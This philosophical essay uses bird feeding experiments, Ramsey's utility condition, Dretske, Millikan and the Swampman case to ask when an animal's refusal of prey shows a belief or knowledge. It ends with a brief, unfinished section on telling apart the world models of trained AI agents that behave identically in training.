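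In 1958 the American biologist Jane Van Zandt Brower published experiments with caged Florida scrub jays. She gave some of the jays monarchs, which they learned to refuse, and then offered them viceroys. She offered other jays viceroys without first giving them monarchs. The jays that had learned to refuse monarchs mostly refused viceroys too, while the others were much more willing to eat them. So the trained jays refused viceroys mainly because of their experience with monarchs.

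A later experiment varied the birds' past meals more finely. Florida has another relative of the monarch, the mahogany-brown queen, and the viceroys there are darker than those further north. *Mimicry-Related Variation in Wing Color of Viceroy Butterflies (Limenitis archippus)* (Ritland and Brower, 2002) describes how red-winged blackbirds first ate a series of either queens or monarchs and then could attack light and dark viceroys. The birds that had eaten queens were more averse to the dark viceroys. Those that had eaten monarchs tended to avoid the light ones and attack the dark ones. General wariness after a bad meal can't explain this, because it would have made both groups avoid the same viceroys.

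We would naturally say that such a bird mistakes the viceroy for one of the insects that made it sick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a person making the same kind of mistake, seeing a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street as a cat. The newspaper is the target of the mistake, and "cat" is the content. For the jay, the target is the viceroy and the content is something like "poisonous". If viceroys are harmless, the jay's belief is false and causes it to miss a meal.

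### The taste of a viceroy

Biologists were wrong to think that viceroys are harmless, at least in Florida. David Ritland, then a graduate student, and Lincoln Brower tore the wings off monarchs, queens and viceroys so that birds would have to judge them by taste rather than by wing pattern. They fed the bodies to red-winged blackbirds, along with a butterfly that the birds normally eat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Research Exposes Myth on Butterfly Coloring* (1991), Ritland recorded whether the birds ate each body and, if they didn't, how long they handled it.

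Ritland and Brower (1991), in *The viceroy butterfly is not a batesian mimic*, reported that viceroys were as unpalatable as monarchs and significantly more unpalatable than Florida queens. In a separate experiment, described in Ritland (1991), *Unpalatability of viceroy butterflies (Limenitis archippus) and their purported mimicry models*, blackbirds ate 98 per cent of the control butterflies' abdomens whole, 65 per cent of the queens' and 40 per cent of the viceroys'. They rejected nearly a third of the viceroys after a single peck.

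None of this changed what Jane Brower's jays had done in the 1950s, which was to refuse viceroys because of their experience with monarchs. But biologists who had described such birds as deceived now had reason to think the birds had been right all along. Nobody could have discovered this by watching the refusals more closely. The Los Angeles Times reported the new view that the birds benefit too, because they learn the same lesson from every butterfly with that pattern.

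In parts of Florida where queen butterflies are common, viceroys are fairly palatable, but where queens are scarce, viceroys have stronger chemical defences. A jay that flew from one region to the other could refuse viceroys in both and be wrong only where queens are common.

How much the taste test changed also depends on exactly what the jay believes:

| What the jay takes the viceroy to be | If viceroys are tasty and harmless | If viceroys taste foul |
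|---|---|---|
| Orange with black veins | True | True |
| A monarch | False | False |
| Nasty to eat | False | True |
| Poisonous | False | True only if they also cause illness |

The jay is mistaken if it takes the viceroy for a monarch, however the viceroy tastes. But if it believes that the viceroy tastes bad, the 1991 results imply that its belief is true. Those results don't settle whether a belief that the viceroy is poisonous would be true, because the blackbird tests showed that viceroys taste bad, not that they make birds ill.

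Monarchs provide a clearer example of a false belief. Suppose a jay has vomited after eating a poisonous monarch and now refuses one that was raised on a plant without the poisons. If the jay takes this butterfly to be poisonous, it is wrong, though it would be right to take it for a monarch. Harmless look-alikes of another species are harder to find than the textbooks suggested. *Evaluating an Alleged Mimic of the Monarch Butterfly* describes a candidate, the Mexican pine white, which captive birds readily ate while refusing monarchs, though there was some evidence that it is mildly unpalatable. To use it as an example of false belief, we would also need a bird that refused it because of its experience with monarchs.

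### The problem of error

Someone could object that the jay has not made a mistake. We could say that it rightly takes the harmless butterfly to be orange with black veins, rather than wrongly taking it to be poisonous. The belief in the first row of the table is true whatever we discover about viceroys, and it fits the refusals just as well. The problem of error is why we should attribute a belief that is sometimes false when we could attribute one that is always true.

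The problem is worst for theories that explain content by causes. *Covariance II* describes how it arises for what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. Suppose both cats and small dogs at dusk reliably cause a certain symbol in my mind. The theory then implies that the symbol means "cat or small dog at dusk", so I make no mistake when I apply it to a small dog at dusk. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted content contains an "or". Similarly, if monarchs and viceroys both reliably cause the jay's state, the theory implies that the state means "monarch or viceroy", so the jay is never wrong about either.

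Considering the jay's past does not automatically help. Altschul (2015) asks what makes a person's perception represent only one thing, rather than either of two, if they have often mistaken one for the other. The same question arises for a jay that has refused a hundred viceroys, because those refusals are part of its past.

We can't just accept that the jay is never wrong, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think a state can represent things only if it can also misrepresent them. If nothing could count as the jay being wrong about a butterfly, it is hard to see what we would add by saying it has a belief about the butterfly rather than just a reaction to it.

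Ramsey's utility condition does better than the causal theory here because it covers the refusal's results as well as its causes. On this condition, to believe *p* is to act in ways that are useful if and only if *p*. If the jay believed only that the butterfly was orange with black veins, refusing it would have to be useful whenever it had those markings. But a jay that refuses a harmless butterfly with those markings misses a meal, so this cannot be the content of the belief. "Monarch or viceroy" fails for the same reason if viceroys are harmless. "Harmful to eat" meets the condition, because refusing is useful when the butterfly is harmful and not when it is harmless. If that is the content, a jay that refuses a harmless viceroy has a false belief.

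*Teleosemantics* applies similar reasoning to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call represents the circumstance in which the response to it would help the monkeys survive. An eagle call set off by a harmless bird would therefore be false, even if that kind of bird often set it off.

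So the utility condition does allow for error, which is an advantage, but it doesn't deliver the error people usually attribute to the jay, that of mistaking a viceroy for a monarch. Refusing a butterfly is useful if it tastes foul and not useful if it is harmless, whether it is a viceroy or a monarch, and the jay probably does not care which species it is eating. By this standard, "monarch" describes the jay's belief no better than "orange with black veins" does.

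A false belief that happens to be useful is a harder case for the condition. Suppose a jay refuses a harmless viceroy and flies off just before a cat springs at the leaf. The refusal was extremely useful, but not because the viceroy was harmful. In his unfinished book, Ramsey dealt with such cases by distinguishing a belief's "primary utility" from its other benefits. *Ramsey’s Reliabilism* (Tang 2025) quotes his example of a man who believes in hell and so avoids doing what would send him there. If hell exists, this conduct saves him from it, and that is the belief's primary utility. The conduct might also have good or bad effects in this life, but these don't depend on whether the belief is true.

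That excludes the cat, but we can tell which benefits are primary only if we already know what the belief is about, which the utility condition was supposed to determine. We leave out the escape from the cat because we assume that the jay's belief is about the butterfly. Ramsey wrote that if the pragmatist definition made the other benefits relevant, it would need qualifying clauses or might have to be abandoned.

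The utility condition gives us an account of error only if we judge each refusal by the butterfly refused, rather than judging the habit of refusing. On the values used earlier, a harmless insect is worth +1 to the bird and a poisonous one −10. In a wood where 20 of every 100 orange and black butterflies are poisonous, a jay that ate all 100 would gain 80 and lose 200, leaving it 120 worse off than one that refused them all. Refusing them all is therefore a useful habit there, although four out of five refusals waste a meal. If we applied the condition to the habit, we would have no reason to call any of these refusals a mistake.

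### Ramsey's account of knowledge

Even a true belief about a butterfly may be true only by luck, so we need to ask when it amounts to knowledge. Ramsey took this up in "Knowledge", a note of about a page that he wrote in 1929 and that Braithwaite printed in *The Foundations of Mathematics*. He had always said, he wrote, that a belief was knowledge if it was:

1. true,
2. certain,
3. obtained by a reliable process.

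According to the preprint of *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, Ramsey used "certain" to mean practically certain, not beyond all possible doubt. He observed that we say "I know" whenever we feel certain, without asking whether our way of forming the belief was reliable. But if we did ask, we would stay certain only if we thought it was.

Ramsey was unhappy with the word "process". It seems to suit inference, but even correct reasoning does not produce knowledge if it starts from a false premise. It seems to suit memory less well, unless we mean the causal chain between an event and our remembering it.

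He therefore proposed a more exact version, in which the belief must be "caused by what are not beliefs", in a way that we can more or less rely on to give true beliefs. If other beliefs occur along the way, they must all be true. For example, suppose I believe that today is Sunday and conclude that the shop is shut. If it is Monday and the shop is shut for a funeral, my belief about the shop is true, but it is not knowledge, because I inferred it from a false belief.

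Reliabilist theories explain knowledge or reasonable belief by the reliability of its source. Most date from the 1960s or later, and Tang shows that Ramsey anticipated more of them than people usually realise. Three years before the note, in "Truth and Probability", Ramsey argued that we can praise or blame a single opinion only for being true or false. When we call it reasonable, we are praising the habit that produced it. An opinion can be reasonable but false if it came from a generally good habit.

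Ramsey's example of such a habit closely resembles the jay's. Whenever a certain person thinks that a toadstool is yellow, they conclude that it is unwholesome. Ramsey held that it is generally best for their degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome to equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

The person does not have to know this proportion, a point Tang stresses against commentators who take Ramsey to be talking about known frequencies. This matters for animals, because a jay has presumably never wondered how reliable its methods are. If Ramsey had required it to know that, no jay could know anything, but on Tang's reading the methods only need to be reliable.

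### Four jays that behave alike

Imagine four jays, each of which was sick soon after eating an orange butterfly with black veins. Each now refuses another such butterfly, and is certain that it is poisonous. (Their refusals don't prove that they are certain, as we saw, so this is something we have to assume.) They differ in what made them sick, in the woods they live in, and in the butterfly now in front of them:

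| Jay | What made it sick | Poisonous butterflies of this appearance in its wood | The butterfly it refuses | Its belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned jay | The butterfly's poison | Nearly all | Poisonous | Knowledge |
| The fooled jay | The butterfly's poison | Nearly all | A harmless mimic | False |
| The infected jay | A virus | Nearly all | Poisonous | True by luck |
| The jay among mimics | The butterfly's poison | 20 in 100 | Poisonous | True by luck |

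The poisoned jay meets all of Ramsey's conditions. The poison caused its illness, the illness caused its belief, and a belief formed that way will nearly always be true in a wood like this. So if jays can know anything, this one knows that the butterfly is poisonous.

The fooled jay has the same past as the jay with knowledge and lives in the same kind of wood. If we swapped the butterflies in front of them without their noticing, the jay with knowledge would have the false belief instead. The fooled jay's belief is still reasonable in Ramsey's sense, since it comes from a habit that usually leads to the truth. It is false only because the jay happened to meet one of the few harmless mimics.

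The infected jay is more puzzling. Suppose it ate one of the rare harmless butterflies and a virus made it sick an hour later. It now believes, correctly, that the butterfly in front of it is poisonous, but the poison in these butterflies played no part in forming that belief. The jay would have learned to refuse them even if none had ever been poisonous, so it seems wrong to say that it knows this one is.

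Ramsey's first version does not clearly give that result. The infected jay formed its belief by avoiding what it had eaten before it became ill, as the poisoned jay did. If that process is reliable for one, it is presumably reliable for the other. His more exact version may help, because it requires any intermediate beliefs to be true. If the jay first concluded that the butterfly had made it sick, that conclusion was false, so the belief based on it is not knowledge.

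But the experiments on rats suggest that an animal can learn to avoid a food without drawing any conclusion about what made it ill. If the jay's illness produced its belief about these butterflies directly, the belief did not rest on a false one that would keep it from being knowledge. It would be odd if such a jay had knowledge but one that drew a false conclusion did not.

It is better to describe the causes more narrowly. Becoming ill from something in a food is a good guide to whether the food is poisonous, unlike becoming ill from a virus after eating it. Ramsey's wording allows this distinction, since he asked whether the belief was caused "in a way or with accompaniments" that we can rely on. According to *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who defended a reliabilist theory in the 1970s, noticed that Ramsey's account has both causal and reliabilist elements.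 The infected jay shows why it needs both. But Ramsey did not say how narrowly we should describe the causes, and if we describe them narrowly enough, any true belief will count as reliable.

The butterfly that the jay among mimics ate was poisonous and did make it sick, and the jay is right that the one in front of it is poisonous too. But if it had landed on a different branch, it would probably have refused a harmless butterfly just as confidently. Beliefs that it forms in this way are false 80 times in 100, so this one is true by luck. The jay differs from the poisoned jay in the other butterflies around it, not in its history or the butterfly it is looking at.

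How reliable the jay is depends on which butterflies we count. Under Ramsey's toadstool rule, we count all yellow toadstools. Tang points out that the wholesome ones might be the only ones people ever see, and suggests counting only those that the person believes to be yellow. Similarly, if the mimics in the jay's wood fly only at dusk, when jays are asleep, the jay may be perfectly reliable about the butterflies it meets. If it lives in one corner of the wood where every butterfly with that appearance is poisonous, we have to decide whether to count butterflies in that corner or in the whole wood. As far as I can see, Ramsey's account doesn't settle this, and the verdict on the jay depends on it.

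Certainty is a mistake for this jay even when the butterfly is poisonous. By the toadstool rule, its degree of belief should be 0.2. A jay with that degree of belief would still refuse the butterfly, since with these values any degree of belief above 1/11 is enough. Its belief would be reasonable, though it would not be knowledge, because the jay would not be certain. Both the certain jay and the cautious one are right to refuse, but only the cautious one has a reasonable belief.

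Matching the proportion is not enough to make a belief reasonable. Tang describes a weather forecaster who knows that it rains on 70 per cent of days in Bali and therefore gives a 70 per cent chance of rain every day, in or out of the monsoon. The forecasts match the overall frequency of rain, but the forecaster ignores evidence about the particular day. Similarly, if all the poisonous butterflies in the jay's wood were dark and all the harmless ones light, a jay that could see the difference should not believe to degree 0.2 that each butterfly was poisonous. Ritland's blackbirds could tell light viceroys from dark ones, so it is reasonable to expect this of a bird.

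Hunger would eventually make the certain jay and the cautious jay behave differently. With a harm of 10, the cautious jay starts to eat when a meal is worth more than 2.5, and four times out of five nothing bad happens. The certain jay keeps refusing, so it never finds out how many of the butterflies are harmless. Ramsey described people in the same position in another 1929 paper. He imagined that the whole human race had always supposed, for no reason, that strawberries cause stomach-ache, and so had never eaten any. Their mistake, he wrote, was that "they did not experiment". They saw no point in trying a strawberry because they thought they already knew what would happen.

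## Chicks that refuse without any bad experience

The people in Ramsey's strawberry story had never had a stomach-ache from a strawberry, yet they refused them all. Some birds likewise refuse prey that has never harmed them. Refusing dangerous prey is as useful to these birds as it is to Ramsey's chicken, so they can meet the utility condition without any unpleasant experiences. By comparing them with birds that learned from such experiences, we can ask what the experiences add.

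### Chicks and painted mealworms

Morgan concluded that the chicks in his study inherit no acquaintance with the nature of anything. Schuler and Hesse (1985), in *On the Function of Warning Coloration*, tested chicks on the day they hatched, before they had eaten anything. They painted dead mealworms with harmless finger paint, some green and others yellow with four black rings. Three times that day, they put pairs of chicks in an arena with five mealworms of each kind for up to five minutes. They watched one chick in each pair.

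The 17 chicks in the study ate an average of 4.41 green mealworms and 0.41 black-and-yellow ones. But they did not avoid the black-and-yellow ones on sight. Seven chicks pecked a black-and-yellow mealworm first and ten pecked a green one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After pecking a green mealworm, they often picked it up and sometimes ate it, whereas no chick went beyond a peck in its first attack on a black-and-yellow one. So Morgan could have been right that chicks peck at nearly everything and still have missed an inherited caution about what to swallow.

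The chicks stopped only after touching the mealworm, but the pattern must have put them off rather than the taste of the paint. Schuler and Hesse checked this by mixing the same yellow and black paints in the same proportions, which made a dark olive, and giving older chicks a choice between olive mealworms and ringed ones. In the first three sessions, seven of the chicks they watched ate something, and all seven ate an olive mealworm first.

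Unfamiliarity can't explain the first experiment either, because a chick that has never eaten has no familiar food. A liking for green might have contributed to the result. *In paired preference tests, domestic chicks innately choose the colour green* reports that chicks hatched in darkness preferred green objects to red ones. But Schuler and Hesse's chicks did not clearly favour green in their first pecks.

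The caution wore off as the chicks ate ringed mealworms without harm. When pairs in the olive experiment began to eat, they took an average of 0.25 ringed mealworms and 4 olive ones. By their tenth day they took 3.5 ringed and 5 olive, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Schuler and Hesse also offered chicks real cinnabar moth caterpillars, which Morgan had used. These are ringed in black and yellow too, but taste foul. None of the seven pairs of chicks ate one in eight days. On average, each chick attacked the caterpillars only three times, for about two seconds in all. One shook its head and wiped its bill for several minutes. Schuler and Hesse concluded that chicks inherit a predisposition to learn to avoid such prey, which bad experiences then make permanent. The caterpillars' hairs may have helped deter the chicks, along with their taste.

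### Motmots and coral snakes

The turquoise-browed motmot, a Central American relative of the kingfishers, is much more cautious. Motmots eat lizards and probably small snakes, but a coral snake's venom could probably kill a motmot. For *Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator*, Smith (1975) took nine nestlings from their burrows and raised them by hand. Once they could catch their own prey, Smith put painted wooden cylinders about eight centimetres long in their cages and counted the birds' pecks for five minutes. The pattern covered the whole cylinder in some tests and only one end in others.

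| Pattern | Pecks at a fully painted cylinder | Share of pecks at the painted end when the rest was bare |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow with red rings, like a coral snake | 0 | 15% |
| Yellow with red stripes along its length | 60 | 47% |
| Green with blue rings | 89 | 67% |

The motmots flew to the opposite corner from the fully painted coral-snake model, and many gave alarm notes. They did not react this way to rings of other colours or to red and yellow stripes. When a model had red and yellow rings at only one end, they aimed 80 per cent of their pecks at the other end.

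The motmot nestlings could hardly have learned to avoid the coral snake pattern, because motmots nest in burrows and the nestlings had had no chance to see a coral snake. Smith points out that even wild motmots in that area had no mildly poisonous snake with the pattern to learn from, and a deadly one would kill a bird before it could learn. Schuler and Hesse cite later work by Smith in which inexperienced birds from regions without coral snakes did not avoid the pattern. This suggests that the avoidance evolved where the snakes were a danger.

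It is hard to rule out learning altogether, because a chick that has never been fed may still have learned something relevant before hatching. *How not to identify innate behaviors* considers a chick that learns inside its egg to peck at red spots on the shell, and so pecks at red seeds after hatching. There is no sign that anything like this happened to the motmots.

### Learning from another bird's disgust

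A bird can also learn to avoid something by watching another bird's bad experience with it. In 1998 Johnston, Burne and Rose let day-old chicks watch another chick peck a bead coated in methyl anthranilate, a bitter liquid. The chick that pecked shook its head, wiped its beak and then avoided similar beads. For at least 24 hours, the chicks that had watched avoided them about as much as the chicks that had pecked.

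Chicks did not avoid the beads after watching another chick peck one coated in water, so seeing a peck was not enough. They also did not avoid them when the other chick tasted the bitter bead out of sight, so they needed to see what happened to the other chick.

Older birds may not learn this way. In *Social learning influences the preferences of domestic hens for novel food* (Sherwin, Heyes and Nicol, 2002), 64 hens watched others eat red or green mash, which was either ordinary or bitter. The hens eating bitter mash shook their heads at least twice as often as those eating ordinary mash. The watching hens then chose between red and green mash, both ordinary. Red made up 32 per cent of what they ate if they had watched a hen eat bitter red mash, and 35 per cent if the red mash had been ordinary. Green made up 69 per cent if they had watched a hen eat bitter green mash, and 77 per cent if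 the green mash had been ordinary. Neither the bitterness nor the head-shaking had a significant effect on what the watching hens ate.

One possible reason is that the hens eating the bitter mash kept pecking at it, which gave the watching hens conflicting signs, whereas the chicks gave up on the bead. Age may matter too. Other birds can also learn from others' misfortunes. Sherwin and colleagues cite experiments in which red-winged blackbirds avoided a coloured food after watching another bird eat it and fall ill. *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure* describes a similar study of 191 tagged wild blue tits and great tits, using coloured almond flakes.

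A chick that has only watched another chick peck the bead has no memory of its taste, so such a memory can't explain why it refuses. But it might have caught the other chick's disgust, as people can feel queasy when they see someone else retch. So its refusal is not much better evidence of a belief than the refusal of a chick that pecked.

### A chicken with no past

A bird with no past at all would resemble the Swampman that Donald Davidson imagined in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson argued that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and cannot mean house by the word "house",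 because it never learned the word from houses. He did not think it had any thoughts at all.

Suppose lightning produces a swamp chicken, an exact copy of a chicken that has learned to refuse striped caterpillars. The copy refuses them too, although it has never seen one. This would not have been a problem for Davidson's view, since he did not think dogs had beliefs.

We can now compare four birds. To isolate the effect of the past, suppose that they would all behave identically in any test we gave them from now on, unlike the real chicks and motmots. Philosophers disagree about which of them refuse because of a belief:

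| Bird | Why it refuses striped caterpillars | Dretske: learning matters | Millikan: evolution can matter too | Only present tendencies matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taster | It had a bad experience | Yes | Yes | Same answer for all four |
| The watcher | It saw another bird have one | Probably | Yes | Same answer for all four |
| The hatchling | It inherited the tendency | No | Yes, in a simple form | Same answer for all four |
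| The swamp chicken | Lightning happened to make it that way | No | No | Same answer for all four |

### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, wanted to know how what a belief is about could make any difference to what an animal does. Nerves move muscles, and nerves do not seem to care what anything is about. Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was that learning makes the connection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions for an action roughly like this:

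1. Some inner state of the animal goes with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The animal learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

In Butlin's example, a bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets. It pecks some, finds them good to eat, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske would say that the bird now believes there are red pellets in front of it, and that this belief helps explain the pecking.

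Dretske distinguished between what triggers a behaviour and what explains why the animal is set up to behave that way. The sight of stripes triggers the taster's refusal, but it leads to refusing rather than pecking because the taster has had a bad experience with stripes. The sight also triggers the watcher's refusal, but the watcher learned to refuse because stripes went with another bird's disgust, which in turn went with a foul taste.

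The hatchling refuses striped caterpillars because its genes built its nervous system that way. It would refuse them even if every striped caterpillar in its lifetime were harmless, at least until it had tried some. What stripes indicate in its own surroundings did not shape its behaviour, so Dretske would not explain the refusal by a belief.

Daniel Dennett asked why learning should count if evolution does not. The hatchling presumably refuses striped caterpillars because stripes went with poison in its ancestors' lives. Butlin mentions the quick reply that, without the learning requirement, a thermostat would count as acting on thoughts, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He finds this reply unsatisfying. We could exclude plants and thermostats in other ways, such as by requiring an animal to use the same information for different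 purposes, as Starzak and Newen do.

Dretske's better reply relied on a point Elliott Sober had made about natural selection. If a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, this explains why everyone in the choir sings in tune, but not why any one member can. Similarly, selection may explain why nearly all motmots avoid coral snakes, but an individual motmot avoids them because of the genes it got from its parents.

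Karen Neander objected to Sober that selection does more than admit some individuals and reject others. By making a useful gene common, it also makes later animals more likely to combine that gene with others into something more complex. A nervous system that responds to red and yellow rings, but not red and yellow stripes, would be very unlikely to have arisen otherwise. This seems right, so the dangers this motmot's ancestors faced do help explain why it avoids the pattern. Other birds faced those dangers, but it isn't clear why that should decide whether the motmot has a belief.

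The real chicks that met cinnabar caterpillars began with an inherited caution and ended with a learned refusal. On Dretske's view, a belief began to explain the refusal at some point in those two seconds of contact. This is not absurd, since beliefs have to begin at some point. But learning and inheritance are not cleanly separate, because a chick must inherit the ability to learn from a foul taste. *How not to identify innate behaviors* quotes the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's joke that animals have an "innate schoolmarm".

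The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, observe that ordinary conditioning counts as mental representation if the conditions are correct, and argue that the conditions leave out features that human representation must have. Butlin objects that even AlexNet, a program trained to label pictures, meets them, although it pursues no goal. The rats described earlier, which were ill once after drinking sugar water and now refuse it, also appear to meet all three conditions, yet they will still press a lever to get some.

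### Millikan on evolution

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, gave evolution the role that Dretske reserved for learning. Her theory, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), starts from biological functions. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because that is how hearts helped our ancestors survive. Inner states get their content in a similar way. Roughly, a state is about whatever had to be true for the behaviour it caused to help the animal's ancestors.

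Fleeing from red and yellow rings helped the motmots' ancestors when the rings belonged to a dangerous snake. A motmot that flees from a painted stick is therefore making a mistake, even though the stick has red and yellow rings. The taster's state also gets its content from evolution, though less directly. The taster inherited a way of learning whose function is to make birds refuse harmful food, and the state this learning produced has the same function.

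We shouldn't take Millikan to mean that a hatchling believes things just as a person does. She later argued that the simplest representations describe and direct at once. With a food call, for example, a hen tells her chicks both that there is food and to come and eat it. A hatchling's state might amount to "danger, keep off", which is close to "to be avoided", the content that Ramsey's condition most strictly supports. This state differs from a belief that could combine with many desires, such as the murderer's belief about which caterpillars to put in a rival's salad.

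The swamp chicken is the hardest case for Millikan. It has no ancestors, so nothing in it has a function of the kind her theory requires. She accepted this result, and had written three years before Davidson's article that an accidental duplicate of herself would have no beliefs, fears or hopes. Many people find this incredible. A farmer who discovered that a hen had come out of a swamp the night before would still predict its behaviour in the same way, and would be right just as often.

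Davidson's comparison with sunburn offers a reply. Two patches of damaged skin can be identical, yet only one is sunburnt if the sun damaged only one. If belief is like sunburn, an exact copy of a believer can lack the belief. But this reply is unsatisfying because both patches will hurt and peel in the same way, so a doctor treating them hardly needs to know which one the sun damaged. Similarly, if we talk about beliefs mainly to explain and predict behaviour, the swamp chicken's state serves that purpose as well as the taster's.

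Dretske and Millikan could both answer that the swamp chicken's behaviour has a different explanation. We can say why stripes lead the taster to refuse, whereas they have this effect in the swamp chicken by coincidence. This difference is real, but it concerns how the chicken came to be set up this way and does not show that anything is missing from the chicken now.

Dretske's theory gives a rather better account of the swamp chicken. After its first foul meal, the bird has learned something in its own lifetime, so on his theory it can start to have beliefs. On Millikan's theory, at least as she first stated it, the bird might keep learning for years and still have no beliefs, because its way of learning has no evolutionary function either.

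### Present tendencies

Dispositional theories treat a belief as a pattern of tendencies to act. Functional theories treat it as an inner state identified by its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it leads to. If either is right, an exact copy of a believer is also a believer. The four birds have the same tendencies, and the swamp chicken also has the same inner workings as the chicken it copies.

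These theories might not attribute beliefs to any of the four if all four could only refuse. But inherited avoidance is sometimes less rigid than people expect. Schuler and Hesse's chicks gave up their caution after some harmless meals, as they should if their caution expressed a belief that the prey was bad to eat. The tests on the motmots did not establish whether they would do the same.

A critic can object that the problem of error returns if we look only at present tendencies. Dretske and Millikan can identify the taster's mistaken refusals by looking at what accompanied stripes while the tendency formed, but the swamp chicken has no such history.

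The utility condition gives the same reply for the swamp chicken as for the jay, since the swamp chicken also loses a meal when it refuses harmless prey. Poison would make the swamp chicken ill, and illness is bad for it wherever it came from. This answers the objection that even what is useful to an animal depends on its history, through what its organs evolved to do. The reply is convincing for simple cases like this one, but it leaves the problems with the utility condition discussed earlier. Dretske's and Millikan's accounts share some of those problems, because in most birds' histories, as in the yard, what tasted foul was often also poisonous.

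On balance, a bird's present tendencies seem a better guide than its history to whether it has a belief at all. Although the swamp chicken has never tasted a caterpillar, it is hard to see why we should explain its refusals differently from the taster's.

### Ramsey's two descriptions

Ramsey did not have to choose between these theories, but his opening description of the chicken mentions its past and his utility condition does not. All four birds meet the utility condition. The taster clearly fits the opening description, but the hatchling and the swamp chicken do not.

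In the symposium by Ramsey and Moore, the chicken abstains from eating such caterpillars "on account of unpleasant experiences connected with them". The phrase most naturally refers to the chicken's own experiences, but it could also cover a chick that abstains because it watched another chick have an unpleasant experience.

Ramsey's "habits" include instincts. Morelli (2025), in *Habits and Dispositions in Frank Ramsey's Philosophy*, argues that Ramsey also distinguished habits from dispositions. His habits of thought are rules or methods by which people form opinions, and dispositions are the tendencies these habits produce. The toadstool habit, for example, produces the belief that a particular yellow toadstool is unwholesome, and this belief disposes a person to leave it alone.

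The distinction also applies to what a chick might inherit. The taster may have inherited only a method, such as "avoid what tasted foul", and learned from experience to avoid stripes. The hatchling inherited the tendency to avoid stripes directly. In his unfinished book, Ramsey wrote that "habit or instinct" can make judgment disappear, so that a stimulus leads straight to an action. Morelli's example is a person who swats a fly without thinking "it's a fly". The person makes no judgment but may still be acting on a belief.

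Ramsey also supposed that a disposition depends on something more definite. Knowing a date, for example, depends on some "arrangement, trace or record" that learning left in the mind or brain, much as a poker's strength depends on its particles. But he thought we could talk about the disposition without knowing what it depends on. The swamp chicken would have an arrangement just like the one learning left in the original chicken. If we can describe what the swamp chicken is disposed to do without asking about the arrangement, we can presumably do so without asking how the arrangement got there.

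The unpleasant experiences were therefore probably part of Ramsey's example rather than his theory of belief. But this is uncertain because, as Morelli notes, *Facts and Propositions* uses neither "habit" nor "disposition". Ramsey may not have considered a chicken that refused without having learned to.

### Evidence, content and knowledge

Some of the disagreement about the past comes from confusing three roles it could play. It could be evidence of what a bird believes, help make the belief what it is, or determine whether the belief is knowledge.

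A chick's past is evidence of how it will behave. If we know that a chick gave up striped caterpillars after a foul taste but no illness, we can predict that it will eat them when mash hides the taste. If it gave them up after an illness, we should be less confident of this. Even someone who thinks only present tendencies matter would want to know the chick's history, because nobody can test every tendency. In principle, though, enough tests would make that history unnecessary, just as a doctor who has examined a patient thoroughly may no longer need the family history.

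The past matters more if it helps determine what a belief is about. Suppose that one bird learned to refuse striped caterpillars from their taste and another from getting ill, and that the two would now behave alike however we changed the taste, their hunger or the consequences. If only present tendencies matter, their beliefs have the same content. On a historical theory of content, one could believe that the caterpillars are nasty and the other that they are poisonous. No future test could reveal this difference, since we have supposed that the birds would always behave alike. Some will conclude that behaviour is a poor guide to content, and others that the supposed difference isn't worth drawing. The second view is more attractive for chickens, which can't tell us which they meant.

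How a bird came to have a belief can matter to whether it has knowledge, even if it doesn't determine what the belief is about. Ramsey required knowledge to come from a reliable process, which a bird can inherit. In a forest where nearly everything with red and yellow rings is venomous, a motmot that avoids the pattern will nearly always be right, and not by luck. If it has beliefs, it may know that the snake in front of it is dangerous without ever having learned this. A chick that sees another shake its head at a bead can know that the bead is bitter if other chicks seldom shake their heads at good food.

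The swamp chicken may be right that the caterpillar is poisonous, but only because lightning happened to copy a well-informed chicken. It could just as easily have produced a bird that refused grain. So the swamp chicken has a true belief without knowledge. The same lack of knowledge explains much of what seems wrong with Swampman. People can't recognise a friend they have never met or remember a dinner they did not attend, but they often have beliefs about strangers and about dinners they missed.

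## Trained AI agents: what their choices reveal about their model of the world

An AI agent here is any program that chooses actions. Developers who train one can know its past far better than anyone knows a chicken's. They choose the environment it learns in and the reward it gets, and they can record everything it does and offer it the same choice a thousand times. An agent's world model is its internal picture of how its environment works, which it uses to choose actions. Since 2024 researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have proved theorems about when an agent's choices do and don't reveal its world model.

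### An agent that avoids red items

Suppose developers train an agent to collect items from a store. Taking a harmless item adds 1 point to its score, taking a harmful one subtracts 9, and leaving an item adds nothing. Half the items are harmful. In training, all the harmful items are red and all the harmless ones are blue. The agent ends up taking every blue item and leaving every red one.

At least three quite different agents would do this:

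- The red-avoider has the goal of avoiding red things, and does not represent harm at all.
- The dye-blamer has the goal of avoiding harm, and believes that the red dye causes it.
- The sign-reader also has the goal of avoiding harm, but believes that a toxin makes items both harmful and red, so that red is only a sign.

Every item in training is either red and harmful or blue and harmless, and the three agents respond to each kind in the same way as one another, so no amount of training behaviour could distinguish them. Their history doesn't distinguish them either, even on a historical theory of content, because red and harm always occurred together in it, as foul taste and poison did in the chicken's yard.

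To separate them we need an intervention, which means changing something in the environment ourselves. Secretly painting a harmless item red would not be enough. All three agents would leave it, just as a jay refuses a harmless look-alike. The agent has to know what we changed:

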